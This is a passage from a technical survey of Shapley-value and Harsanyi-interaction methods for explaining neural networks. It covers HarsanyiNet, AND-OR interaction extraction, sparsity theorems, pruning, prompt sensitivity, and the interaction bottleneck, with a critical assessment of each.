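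Sampling methods needed thousands of runs to come close to HarsanyiNet's accuracy. But full enumeration also gives exact values on small tables like these, so the design is much more useful for images.

### How many interactions the network can hold

A HarsanyiNet with M units can have at most M nonzero dividends, and fewer if several units share a receptive field. The Harsanyi-MLP has 300 units, more than the 255 nonempty sets of inputs in Yeast but fewer than the 4,095 in Census. The Harsanyi-CNN for CIFAR-10 has more than 1.3 million neurons, but the channels at each location share a receptive field, so these neurons can cover at most 2,560 of the roughly 10^77 sets of its 256 input locations.

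Some simple functions have far too many dividends for this design. One example is the function that outputs 1 when at least one of 20 binary inputs is present, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary network can compute it with two ReLU units, as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of inputs present. But when all 20 are present, every nonempty set of inputs has a dividend of 1 or −1, so a HarsanyiNet would need 1,048,575 units to compute the same function.

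This restriction is also why HarsanyiNet does not contradict the hardness results for general networks. A small ordinary network, such as one that imitates a weighted vote, can have exponentially many nonzero dividends. A HarsanyiNet needs a unit for each one, so it would need exponentially many units to compute the same function.

Chen and colleagues argue that M interactions are enough for real tasks, because in the ordinary trained networks they examined, most of a sample's dividends were close to zero. But if different samples depend on different sets of input variables, a HarsanyiNet has to cover all those sets with the same M receptive fields, although each sample can activate different units.

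*Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such variation in a related setting. It calculated dividends for two trained image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using the networks' internal blocks as players instead of the inputs. The networks have 8 and 16 blocks, few enough to evaluate every combination. Many images shared a core of strong interactions, but the strongest ones also varied with the image and the predicted class. The dividends were concentrated in a minority of sets but were not strictly sparse, and the smaller ones still affected predictions, especially in the deeper network. Interactions among blocks may behave differently from interactions among inputs, so HarsanyiNet's own accuracy is a more direct test of whether M units are enough.

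### Which model and which inputs the scores explain

The guarantee covers only networks with this architecture. A bank that already uses an ordinary network to assess credit applicants would have to train a HarsanyiNet to replace it. The two networks might agree on nearly every applicant but combine the inputs differently, so exact Shapley values for the new network would not explain the old one's decisions. To explain those, the bank would need sampling or proven bounds like those of Boetius and colleagues.

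The baseline is part of the architecture too. The network subtracts it from the inputs, so the theorem allows any fixed baseline. Chen and colleagues set it to zero. A user who later prefers another baseline can't just reapply the formula. In the four-unit example, suppose masking c sets it to 0.5 instead of 0. The fourth unit then stays active when only c is masked, and the output falls from 12 to 11 instead of to 6. The Shapley value of c under this baseline is 1/3, but the formula still gives 2.

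An input whose actual value is zero counts as absent, so it gets a score of zero and turns off every unit whose receptive field contains it. If a table records "no previous default" as 0, for example, that fact can't improve an applicant's result. Whoever prepares the data therefore has to consider the zero baseline when choosing codes.

For images, an ordinary convolution, max pooling and a ReLU first turn the image into a grid of locations, 16 by 16 for CIFAR-10, and HarsanyiNet treats all the features at one location as a single input. The Shapley values are exact for these locations. They do not determine an exact Shapley value for any pixel, because each location depends on several pixels and neighbouring locations can share pixels.

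The distinction matters more when the first stage is deep. For two harder datasets, Chen and colleagues used features from inside VGG-16, a large pretrained network, as the inputs. Each location in those features summarises a wide area of the photograph. Masking one location doesn't remove the matching patch from the calculation, because the features at other locations still carry information about it. Sum-of-Parts avoids this by masking the image before its backbone runs.

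### Larger tasks and the cost of the design

HarsanyiNet reached 95.48% accuracy on one of these harder datasets, Oxford Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. A ResNet-50 reached 97.9%, so HarsanyiNet made more than twice as many mistakes. On the other, a collection of chest X-rays called COVIDx, HarsanyiNet reached 96.75%, slightly above the 96.3% of a network designed for the task. Both results benefit from the pretrained VGG-16 features, so they are weak evidence of how well HarsanyiNet learns from large photographs on its own.

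The loss of accuracy was larger in a later test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2025) reports 67.1% accuracy for HarsanyiNet and 75.3% for ResNet-50. HarsanyiNet had 45 million parameters, compared with ResNet-50's 26 million, and needed about 50% more computation per image.

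HarsanyiNet's explanations also scored well in the same study on a measure that removes the pixels an explanation rates highest and records how far the model's confidence drops. HarsanyiNet scored 0.798 (higher is better), while the best separate explanation method scored 0.706 on ResNet-50 and 0.755 on a Vision Transformer. These scores compare different networks as well as different explanations. Masking one location in a HarsanyiNet turns off every unit tied to it, so the network's confidence may drop quickly whichever explanation selects the pixels. Testing several explanations on the same HarsanyiNet would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues note that even exact Shapley values don't come first on every measure of this kind.

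Training HarsanyiNet takes about twice as long as training an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. One pass through the training data took 205 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 107 for the ordinary network, 243 seconds on MNIST, compared with 127, and 5.0 seconds on Census, compared with 1.9. After training, explaining a prediction adds almost no computation, so the extra training time is easier to justify for a model that has to explain many decisions.

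Exact Shapley values don't make the network more resistant to adversarial attacks. Chen and colleagues used the network's gradients to find small changes to CIFAR-10 images that would cause errors. On the altered images, HarsanyiNet's accuracy fell to 13.83% and a ResNet-18's to 8.21%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. The attack also changed the two networks' Shapley values by similar amounts, 1.44 for HarsanyiNet and 1.50 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figure includes some sampling error because its Shapley values were estimated.

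Fan and colleagues criticise specialised architectures, including HarsanyiNet, for their lower accuracy and extra computation, and note that such networks often can't start from existing pretrained models. Alkhatib and colleagues likewise contrast HarsanyiNet with ViaSHAP, which doesn't prescribe an architecture. Fan and colleagues' method makes small changes to a pretrained network and trains it further, using scores for image patches and the same kind of penalty as ViaSHAP. On ImageNet, the versions based on ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer reached accuracies of 76.3% and 76.8%, slightly higher than the unmodified networks. They also scored a little higher than HarsanyiNet on the pixel-removal measure, with 0.806 and 0.803. But the method's patch scores, like ViaSHAP's scores, are estimates with no proven limit on the error.

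### Designing a network for a different exact score

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, apply the same strategy to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as sets of connected nodes. Their target is the Aumann–Shapley value, a score that doesn't involve masking sets of inputs. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline b to the sample x and adds up each input's effect along the way:

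φ(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative evaluated at b + t(x − b) and t going from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients normally approximates this integral by evaluating the gradient at many points on the line. Feng and colleagues compute it exactly by replacing every operation in the network that isn't a polynomial. Their activation function is z + θz², where θ is a trainable number, so each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. After L blocks, the degree is at most 2^L, and the derivative along the line has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such a polynomial exactly from 2^(L−1) well-chosen points. A network with three blocks needs four gradient evaluations, however many inputs it has, but one with ten blocks needs 512.

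For the polynomial a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc, with all inputs moving together from 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to a is 1 + 3t + 6t². Its integral, a's Aumann–Shapley value, is 4.5, the same as a's Shapley value. The two values agree whenever no input is raised to a power above one. They differ for a²b, where the Shapley values are ½ each but the Aumann–Shapley values are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Squared activations produce many such terms, so the exact scores from these graph networks are generally not Shapley values.

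## Extracting AND and OR interactions from ordinary trained networks

Quanshi Zhang, who co-wrote the HarsanyiNet paper, also leads a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that calculates the dividends of ordinary networks after training. The group masks a sample in every possible way, records the network's outputs and calculates the interactions from them. Its main claim is that a few dozen interactions account for nearly all of a network's behaviour on a sample, and that these interactions are patterns the network has learned.

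### Two kinds of interaction

A dividend works like a logical AND because it contributes to the output only when every input in its set is present. Dividends are awkward for describing functions such as the OR of 20 inputs, which has more than a million of them. Zhang's group therefore introduced OR interactions in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023). An OR interaction contributes when at least one input in its set is present, so the OR of 20 inputs needs only one.

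The AND-OR logical model predicts the output when only the inputs in T are present:

h(T) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(S), summed over all nonempty S ⊆ T, + Σ I_or(S), summed over all S that share at least one input with T.

An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. "At least one input is present" is false only when all the inputs are masked, so an OR effect disappears exactly when masking covers its whole set. Its formula is the dividend formula applied to the inputs that are masked instead of the inputs that remain:

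I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(N without L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

The sum has a minus sign in front because masking removes the effect. If a network outputs 1 when either of two inputs is present, the sum for the pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the pair's OR effect is 1. Each input on its own has an OR effect of 0.

The same outputs can usually be written with either AND interactions or OR interactions alone. The three-input example has four nonzero dividends (1, 2, 3 and 6), but writing it with only OR interactions takes seven effects: 10, 11 and 6 for a, b and c; −9, −6 and −6 for ab, ac and bc; and 6 for abc. Both versions reproduce all eight outputs exactly.

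### How a sparse fit chooses between them

To use both kinds of interaction at once, the group splits each masked output into a part for AND interactions and a part for OR interactions. With n inputs there are 2^n outputs but nearly twice as many possible effects, so infinitely many splits match the outputs exactly. The group picks the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects. This penalty, known in statistics as the lasso, tends to set many effects to exactly zero. In the three-input example, the absolute effects sum to 12 for the dividends and 54 for the OR version. No split can have a sum below 12, because the effects must add up to the full output.

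In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) also let the fitted logical model miss each output by up to ε. They set ε at 2% of the average difference between the network's output on a full sample and its output when that sample is fully masked. Without this tolerance, tiny irregularities in the outputs would produce many spurious effects, especially for large sets of input variables.

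The penalty does not always determine the split between AND and OR interactions. For example, when a and b both equal 1, an effect of 1 for each input reproduces the sum a + b, but so does an AND interaction of 1 combined with an OR interaction of 1 for the pair. The absolute effects add up to 2 in both cases, so a fit could attribute two interactions to a function that has none. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), another paper from the group, acknowledges that the ambiguous split makes the extracted interactions uncertain and describes the problem as unavoidable in real networks.

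### Why matching every output proves little

The group's basic theorem, the universal matching property, is that the AND-OR model reproduces the network's output on every masked input, exactly or within the chosen tolerance. It extends the first section's identity for dividends, which applies to each part of the split separately.

The proof doesn't require v to be a neural network. If we filled the table of outputs with random numbers, the logical model would match them perfectly too. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that a network has learned any particular pattern. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats it as a theoretical guarantee that interactions make up a language model's internal logic. Interactions depend only on outputs, so two networks with the same output on every masked sample have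 the same dividends, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise this doubt themselves, warning that a dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They address it empirically. If interactions are learned patterns, only a few should be needed for each sample, the same ones should recur in other samples and other networks, and each should push the output in a consistent direction.

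### How many interactions are salient

Li and Zhang trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional objects, and divided each object into eight to ten parts. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was more than 5% of the largest effect. Samples typically had 20 to 80 salient interactions, while ten inputs can form 1,024 possible sets.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count on newer models, including language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used ten inputs for language models and image classifiers, and nine for PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional objects. Ten inputs give 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, with no clear trend by size. When they kept only the 100 largest effects, the logical model still predicted the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997.

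This is much better evidence than universal matching, because 100 effects could not reproduce 1,024 random outputs so closely. It shows that the outputs have a short description. Other building blocks might describe them just as briefly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation. The counts also come from a fit optimized for sparsity, and the definition of "salient" varies across studies.

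Go was a harder case. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) analysed KataGo, a program that has beaten top human players. They chose five white and five black stones on each board as inputs and left the other stones in place. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions had negligible effects, leaving 300 to 400 salient ones, most of which involved many stones.

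Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the masking. Removing stones at random often leaves far more of one colour than a real game would, and KataGo's estimate of the winner levels off on such lopsided boards. They subtracted a learned correction for each degree of imbalance and added an extra penalty on interactions among six or more stones. More than 90% of the effects were then small, and a board typically had 100 to 250 salient interactions. The simpler patterns partly result from the penalty, so they are weak evidence that KataGo itself relies on simple shapes. Professional players recognised some of the shapes as sensible but were puzzled by others. For example, one group of three stones favoured white by 1.00 and an overlapping group favoured black by 1.15.

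### Transfer and discriminative power

If a light and a front wheel form a learned pattern, that pair should be salient for many motorbikes. Li and Zhang tested this by listing the most frequent salient interactions in a category and measuring what share of each sample's interactions the list covered. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60–80%. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, a list of 100 covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in photographs of people with glasses and 68.7% of those in photographs of motorbikes, with nine labelled parts in each case.

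A random list of 100 effects would cover only about 10%, since nine parts have 1,022 possible AND and OR effects. But a list of the effects for every single part and every pair would have at most 90 entries, and it might also cover a large share if small sets tend to have strong effects in every sample. This second list would be a fairer comparison for the claim that specific patterns recur.

Li and Zhang also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, some with different architectures. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the share rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger effects. Random sets overlapped by less than 5%.

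Zhang and colleagues found less agreement with a stricter test. They trained two VGG-16 image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, and counted an effect as shared if it was salient with the same sign in both. Only 42.7% of the total positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect were shared. Agreement was 32.75% for sets of six inputs and above 70% for single inputs. They also found that pairs of language models shared many interactions, particularly those involving one or two inputs. For that comparison, they had each pair predict a word that both models ranked first, which favours agreement.

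Li and Zhang measured discriminative power by taking the samples in which an interaction was salient and calculating the fraction in which its effect had the more common sign. The average was usually above 0.8, where 0.5 is an even split. They calculated this within one category at a time, so it measures consistency more than how well an interaction separates categories. An interaction that raises the "motorbike" score on every motorbike might also raise it on a bicycle.

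Their most persuasive results come from networks that should not have learned good patterns. When they gave some training samples random labels, or added noise to the inputs, interactions recurred less across samples and their signs became less consistent. In another test, they coloured all the birds in a dataset blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone was enough to classify the pictures. Interactions among several image patches then became much weaker. Universal matching holds for all of these networks, but the other measures change with what a network has learned.

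### The sparsity theorem

The experiments leave open why interactions should be sparse. Ren and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee it, in the paper that also supplied the motorbike examples. Their theorem concerns AND interactions only, meaning ordinary dividends. Let ū(m) be the average increase in output over the fully masked sample when exactly m inputs are present. In the three-input example, ū(1) is 1, ū(2) is 3 and ū(3) is 12. The theorem has three conditions:

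- No large interactions: every set of more than M inputs has a dividend of zero, for some M smaller than n.
- Rising confidence: ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- No collapse: for some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. A small p means that the network loses confidence slowly as more inputs are masked.

The condition on large interactions holds if all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. The dividend of a set collects the terms of the network's Taylor series that include every input in the set. If the set has more than M inputs, these terms all have order above M, so they are zero.

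The proof works with A(k), the sum of the dividends of all sets of size k. A random choice of m inputs contains a given set of k inputs with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k), summed over k from 1 to M, for m ≥ M.

The same weights explain the example's ū(2). There A(1) and A(2) are both 3, so ū(2) = (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·3 = 3.

Rising confidence means that ū(m) is at least zero, and the no-collapse condition means that it is at most m^p · ū(1). Applying these bounds to the M + 1 largest values of m gives enough equations to determine the M unknown sums. Ren and colleagues conclude that each A(k) is at most of the order of n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction. The bound on δ becomes loose if the sums for different orders nearly cancel in the equation for ū(m).

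A small sum can still hide many large dividends of opposite sign. A network that computes ab − cd, for example, has ū(m) = 0 for every m. Ren and colleagues therefore define η(k) as A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute dividends of size k, so that η(k) is close to zero when nearly everything cancels. The number of dividends of size k whose absolute value is at least τ is then at most

|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|), or roughly n^(p+δ) / (τ · |η(k)|).

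This last step holds for any function, because |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the sum of the absolute dividends, and a fixed sum can include only a limited number of terms of size τ. The three conditions limit A(k) but not η(k), so sparsity follows only if cancellation is mild, which is a fourth requirement in practice. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives the result more simply, as O(n^κ/τ) salient interactions with κ between 0.9 and 1.2, and omits η.

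### How plausible the conditions are

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, using 1,000 passages with ten chosen words in each. They also compared the bound with the actual number of salient interactions for these models and for a small network trained on the TV news data.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B | TV news network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with rising confidence | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% | – |
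| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 | – |
| Salient interactions | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 | 54.4 |
| Upper bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 | 229.1 |

The bound is four to seven times the true count, but well below the 1,024 possible sets. Calculating it requires η, and therefore the dividends, so it can't replace the full computation.

In this comparison, the condition on large interactions excluded only the set of all ten words, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9. They present separate evidence that large sets have effects close to zero in the language models, but they measured those effects after fitting both AND and OR interactions and removing small noise from the outputs, a procedure designed to shrink weak effects. Large ORs violate the condition, and KataGo's many-stone interactions also suggest that the condition can't safely be assumed for every task.

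Rising confidence is plausible for a classifier, since seeing more of a picture or sentence usually makes the answer clearer. But the 84–90% figure is probably somewhat favourable, because the researchers discarded passages for which the model predicted a word such as "the", or for which unmasking the chosen words raised its score too little. Among the passages they kept, those without rising confidence had more salient interactions, for instance 79.7 instead of 50.7 for LLaMA-7B. These interactions were still fairly sparse, so sparsity doesn't require rising confidence.

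Whether the no-collapse condition holds depends on the task. In a purely additive model, one of ten inputs supplies on average a tenth of the full increase, and p is 1. Ren and colleagues found averages close to that, and a p of 1.18 lets the share fall to about 6.6%. The three-input example needs a p of at least 3.4, because much of its output depends on all the inputs being present. When Ren and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Any task that depends on every input at once will cause similar problems, and the paper also lists periodic functions and random noise in the output as cases where sparsity fails.

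The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues drops the limit on large interactions. It keeps the condition that confidence rises and replaces the no-collapse condition with smoothness, which requires the gain from each additional input to change by at most C/n from one step to the next, for a constant C. For each setting, they generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that meet both conditions and calculated the smallest interaction totals that could produce them. They report the 95th percentile of these totals, which describes typical sequences but guarantees nothing about a given network. They also measured cancellation in real models, using a version of η that covers all orders and both kinds of interaction. This η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the samples from language models and 86.9% of those from image classifiers, with averages of 0.376 and 0.247 respectively. These measurements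 support the assumption that the 2024 theorem left open, at least for about ten inputs.

### Pruning

Researchers have begun to use interactions to study other questions, such as why engineers can delete many of a network's parameters without reducing its accuracy, then lose nearly all of that accuracy by deleting a few more. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed increasing shares of the parameters from two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, and recalculated the interactions each time.

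Accuracy stayed at about 92.1% until 14.6% of ResNet-56's parameters and 59.8% of VGG-19's had been removed. By then, interactions among four or more inputs kept only about 30% of their effect, while smaller ones kept 82%. With 39.7% and 77.4% of the parameters removed, accuracy had fallen to 10.3%, close to guessing among ten classes. The smaller interactions kept only 10% of their effect, and the larger ones almost none.

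Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pruned individual parts of twelve networks, four of them language models. Removing parts whose loss did little harm eliminated mostly large interactions, while removing important parts eliminated more small ones. Removing important parts eliminated about 35% of the effect that a second network, trained on the test data, had also learned, compared with about 10% for unimportant parts.

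Li and colleagues conclude that losing small interactions causes the loss of accuracy. Their experiments show that the two occur together, but interactions are calculated from the same outputs that determine accuracy, so a network reduced to guessing can't have kept the interactions that produced its correct answers. Arithmetic also partly explains the early stage. About 96% of the effects removed at that point cancelled each other out, so removing them could hardly change the output on the full image. The finding that pruning removes large interactions first is more informative, and Li and colleagues say they have no proof of why it happens.

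### Prompt sensitivity in language models

Qin and colleagues studied how language models react to trivial changes in a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers" above a list of options. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions in five layouts, and treated the words of the question and its options as inputs.

When a new layout changed a model's answer, about half of the salient interactions changed sign. Another 42.6–47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or more than halved in size, and only 2.7–6.8% were stable. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, with 60–80% unstable in individual examples.

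The instability score is the difference between an interaction's two effects divided by their average absolute size, averaged over all salient interactions, with a maximum of 2. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.268, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.752. Even a score of 1.268 is equivalent to every effect keeping its sign but growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. Instruction tuning, larger size and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the score. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, scored worse than ordinary ones. The ranking barely changed with the threshold for salience.

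Qin and colleagues interpret the results as hidden instability in the models, which may be right because the score agrees with a simpler measure of how often answers change. But some of the instability could come from the method. The effect of a large set combines many outputs with alternating signs, so slight changes in the outputs can add up to a large change in the effect, and large sets were the least stable. The split between AND and OR interactions can also shift from one layout to the next. Adding small random changes to the outputs and measuring how much the interactions change would be a useful control.

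The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that interactions are basic units of a model's knowledge. If changing the capitalization of a prompt alters most of a model's interactions but not its answer, many of those interactions are specific to that exact prompt. The findings on transfer are compatible with this, because they mainly concern the strongest effects and the smallest sets, and require only that the effects have the same sign.

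### The price of computing every dividend

Analysing ten inputs takes 1,024 runs of the network for each sample, followed by a fit with about 2,000 unknowns. The 13 words in one of Qin and colleagues' example questions require 8,192 masked prompts for every layout. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 25 blocks. Analysing all 25 would have taken 33.5 million runs per image, so they used the ten blocks with the strongest activations.

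The researchers therefore have to decide in advance which inputs can interact, and treat everything else as a fixed background. Ren and colleagues chose ten meaningful words per passage and excluded "stop words", very common words that language software often ignores. Lists of these usually include "not". If "not" stays in the background, it can reverse the effect of the other words without appearing in any interaction. Using human-labelled parts also makes transfer easier to find, because a front wheel is then the same input in every motorbike.

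The baseline also varies with the kind of data. Li and Zhang used average values for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits and the centre of the object for three-dimensional points. Zhang and colleagues masked images inside the network, after its first few layers, so their inputs are regions of processed features rather than patches of the picture. A different baseline can turn one dividend into many, as in the formula w(p − 2)(q − 3), so the number of salient interactions depends on both the masking method and the network.

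Ren and colleagues varied the size of the image regions in one test, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, and the interactions stayed sparse. The number of inputs, n, matters more for the theorem, which describes how the interaction count grows with n. The counts for language models and image classifiers all come from ten inputs, so they don't test that growth.

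## Which orders of interaction networks learn

A designer who limits a model to small interactions needs to know how much accuracy the model will lose. Shallow ShapNets did badly on images under such a limit. Yet Zhang's group found few large dividends in ordinary networks, and the ones that different networks shared mostly belonged to small sets. The same group has also reported that networks represent "high-order" interactions strongly, which seems to contradict this, but "order" has a different meaning in that work.

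### Order as the size of the context

*Technical Note* defines the measure behind this claim. It starts from the quantity behind the interaction indices, which for two inputs i and j and a set S of other inputs is

Δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The multi-order interaction I_m(i, j) is the average of this quantity over all sets S of m other inputs. The order m is the size of the context in which the pair interacts, and it ranges from 0 to n − 2. For the pair {a, b} in the three-input example, I_0 is 3 and I_1 is 9.

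To express I_m through dividends, replace each output with the sum of the dividends inside its set. The dividends of sets that lack i, j or both then cancel, which leaves

Δ_ij(S) = Σ I(T ∪ {i, j}), summed over all T ⊆ S.

A given T counts only in contexts that contain all of it. There are C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m, and C(n − 2 − |T|, m − |T|) of them contain T. Averaging therefore gives

I_m(i, j) = Σ [C(n − 2 − |T|, m − |T|) / C(n − 2, m)] · I(T ∪ {i, j}), summed over all T with at most m inputs.

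For a network with 12 inputs, the weights are as follows.

| Inputs in the dividend's set, including i and j | m = 0 | m = 5 | m = 8 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No weight falls as the context grows. At the largest context, the measure adds up every dividend that involves the pair, regardless of set size. A network with only pairwise dividends therefore has the same interaction strength at m = 10 as at m = 0.

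*Technical Note* acknowledges that I_m mixes interactions of different sizes, and defines a "purified" version that averages only the dividends of sets with exactly m + 2 inputs. The later studies of trained networks used the mixed version.

### The interaction bottleneck

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), Deng, Ren and colleagues measured the average absolute value of I_m in image classifiers and in small networks trained on tabular data. They divided each image into 256 patches and sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, with 100 random contexts for each pair and context size. Interactions were usually strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the inputs were present, and weak when about half were. They concluded that networks have difficulty learning interactions of intermediate complexity.

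In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional objects and four language models, including BERT. They report the same U-shaped curve in every one and call the bottleneck universal. In the networks they followed through training, the curve appeared by about the tenth pass through the data and then stayed stable.

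Graph neural networks are an exception. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two such networks to predict molecular properties, with atoms as the inputs. Before training, the interactions were strongest in small contexts. After training, the EGNN network had its strongest interactions with 50–80% of the atoms present on the QM8 dataset, and 50–70% on QM7. Wu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized groups of atoms determine many chemical properties. The network's design also matters, because EGNN connects each atom to its eight nearest neighbours and tends to learn interactions in contexts of about that size.

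### Strong large contexts are compatible with small dividends

Interactions among at most three inputs can produce a U-shaped curve. Suppose a network has 12 inputs, every pair has a dividend of 1, every triple has a dividend of −0.2, and no larger set has a dividend. Each pair belongs to ten triples, so I_m is 1 − 0.2m. This is 1 for an empty context, 0 for a context of five inputs and −1 for a context of all ten other inputs. The strengths in absolute value are therefore 1, 0 and 1, which gives the U shape.

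The curve rules out a purely pairwise network, because the interaction strength in such a network would be the same at every context size. Some interactions must therefore involve at least three inputs, but the curve alone can't establish that any involve more than three.

In the 2021 study, Deng and colleagues also checked sparsity directly by calculating all the dividends of five-layer networks trained on the census and television data. Most were close to zero. Networks of the same kind had strong interactions in large contexts, so sparse dividends are compatible with such interactions. The check did not separate the dividends by the number of variables in each set, so it leaves open whether the large dividends belong to small sets.

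Averaging can produce the U-shape even without learning. If a network's 2^n outputs were independent random numbers, a pair's interactions in different contexts would be independent too, and their average would shrink with the square root of the number of contexts. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5, so the measured strength in the middle would be about a sixteenth of the strength at either end.

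Real networks have much more regular outputs than this, but because of this example, a trained network's curve needs to be compared with an untrained network's. Wu and colleagues compared them and found that convolutional networks seldom depart from the curve they have with random parameters. For these networks, the shape may reflect the architecture and the averaging more than training.

### The proof through gradient variance

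Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck by analysing a single training step. The network's output is v(∅) plus the separate effects of the inputs plus a weighted sum of all the I_m(i, j), where the weight is (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) and each pair counts twice. The change in the network's parameters divides into matching parts. The part for I_m(i, j) contains the average of C(n − 2, m) gradients, one for each context.

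The theorem assumes that these gradients average to zero, and its proof also treats them as independent. Gradients that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so the typical size of the average falls with the square root of the number of contexts. The learning strength is then proportional to

F(m) = (n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1) · √C(n − 2, m)].

With 12 inputs, the strength is 3.4% of its initial value at m = 5 and 9.1% at m = 10, so the predicted curve is much lower at its right end than at its left.

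With 256 patches, the predicted strength at the middle order is about 10^−38 of the strength at m = 0, far too small to match any measured curve. Deng and colleagues replace n with a smaller number, arguing that networks store redundant features, and this brings the prediction close to the measurements. But choosing the number this way makes the match weaker evidence for the theory.

The original prediction fails, probably because of its independence assumption. Two contexts of 127 patches may differ by only one patch, and the network should respond to them similarly. The formula for Δ_ij(S) also suggests that the assumption is wrong. The pair's own dividend appears in every context, so its gradient doesn't cancel when averaged over contexts.

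Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem is about averages over contexts, so it does not show that networks have trouble learning a dividend for a middle-sized set.

### Training networks towards chosen context sizes

To compare networks that rely on different context sizes, Deng and colleagues designed two additions to the training loss. Both use the change in output between a smaller random selection of inputs, S₁, and a larger one that includes it, S₂:

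Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the inputs in S₁ and S₂. The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the separate effects of single inputs. Apart from a constant, Δu is a weighted sum of the I_m up to a context size of about r₂n, with the largest weights near r₁n. An encouraging loss rewards the network for classifying correctly from Δu, and a suppressing loss rewards it for being unable to classify from Δu. Training with either takes about three times as long.

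These losses select context sizes rather than interaction sizes. With many inputs, the dividend of a set of k inputs has a weight of about r₂^k − r₂ · r₁^(k−1) in Δu.

- The "low-order" image networks suppress Δu for shares of 0.7 and 1. The weight is 0.3 for a pair, 0.51 for a triple and 0.96 for a set of ten, so the loss discourages all interactions, and large ones most.
- The "middle-order" networks encourage Δu for shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The weight is 0.28 for pairs and triples but only 0.12 for sets of six, so the loss favours small interactions over middle-sized ones.
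- The "high-order" image networks suppress Δu for shares of 0 and 0.5. In effect, they learn to be unsure of the class when a random half of the image is missing.

The table gives results for AlexNet, an image classifier, and for a five-layer network on the two tabular datasets. The loss gap is the difference between the training and test losses. Adversarial accuracy is the percentage of correct answers after an attacker makes small changes to the inputs.

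| Bias | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet loss gap | Census adversarial accuracy | TV news adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52% | 56.00% | 2.76 | 38.22% | 27.01% |
| Low | 86.97% | 58.68% | 1.66 | 42.40% | 29.76% |
| Middle | 86.65% | 53.88% | – | 15.93% | 23.70% |
| High | 88.68% | 56.12% | 2.88 | 7.31% | 22.00% |

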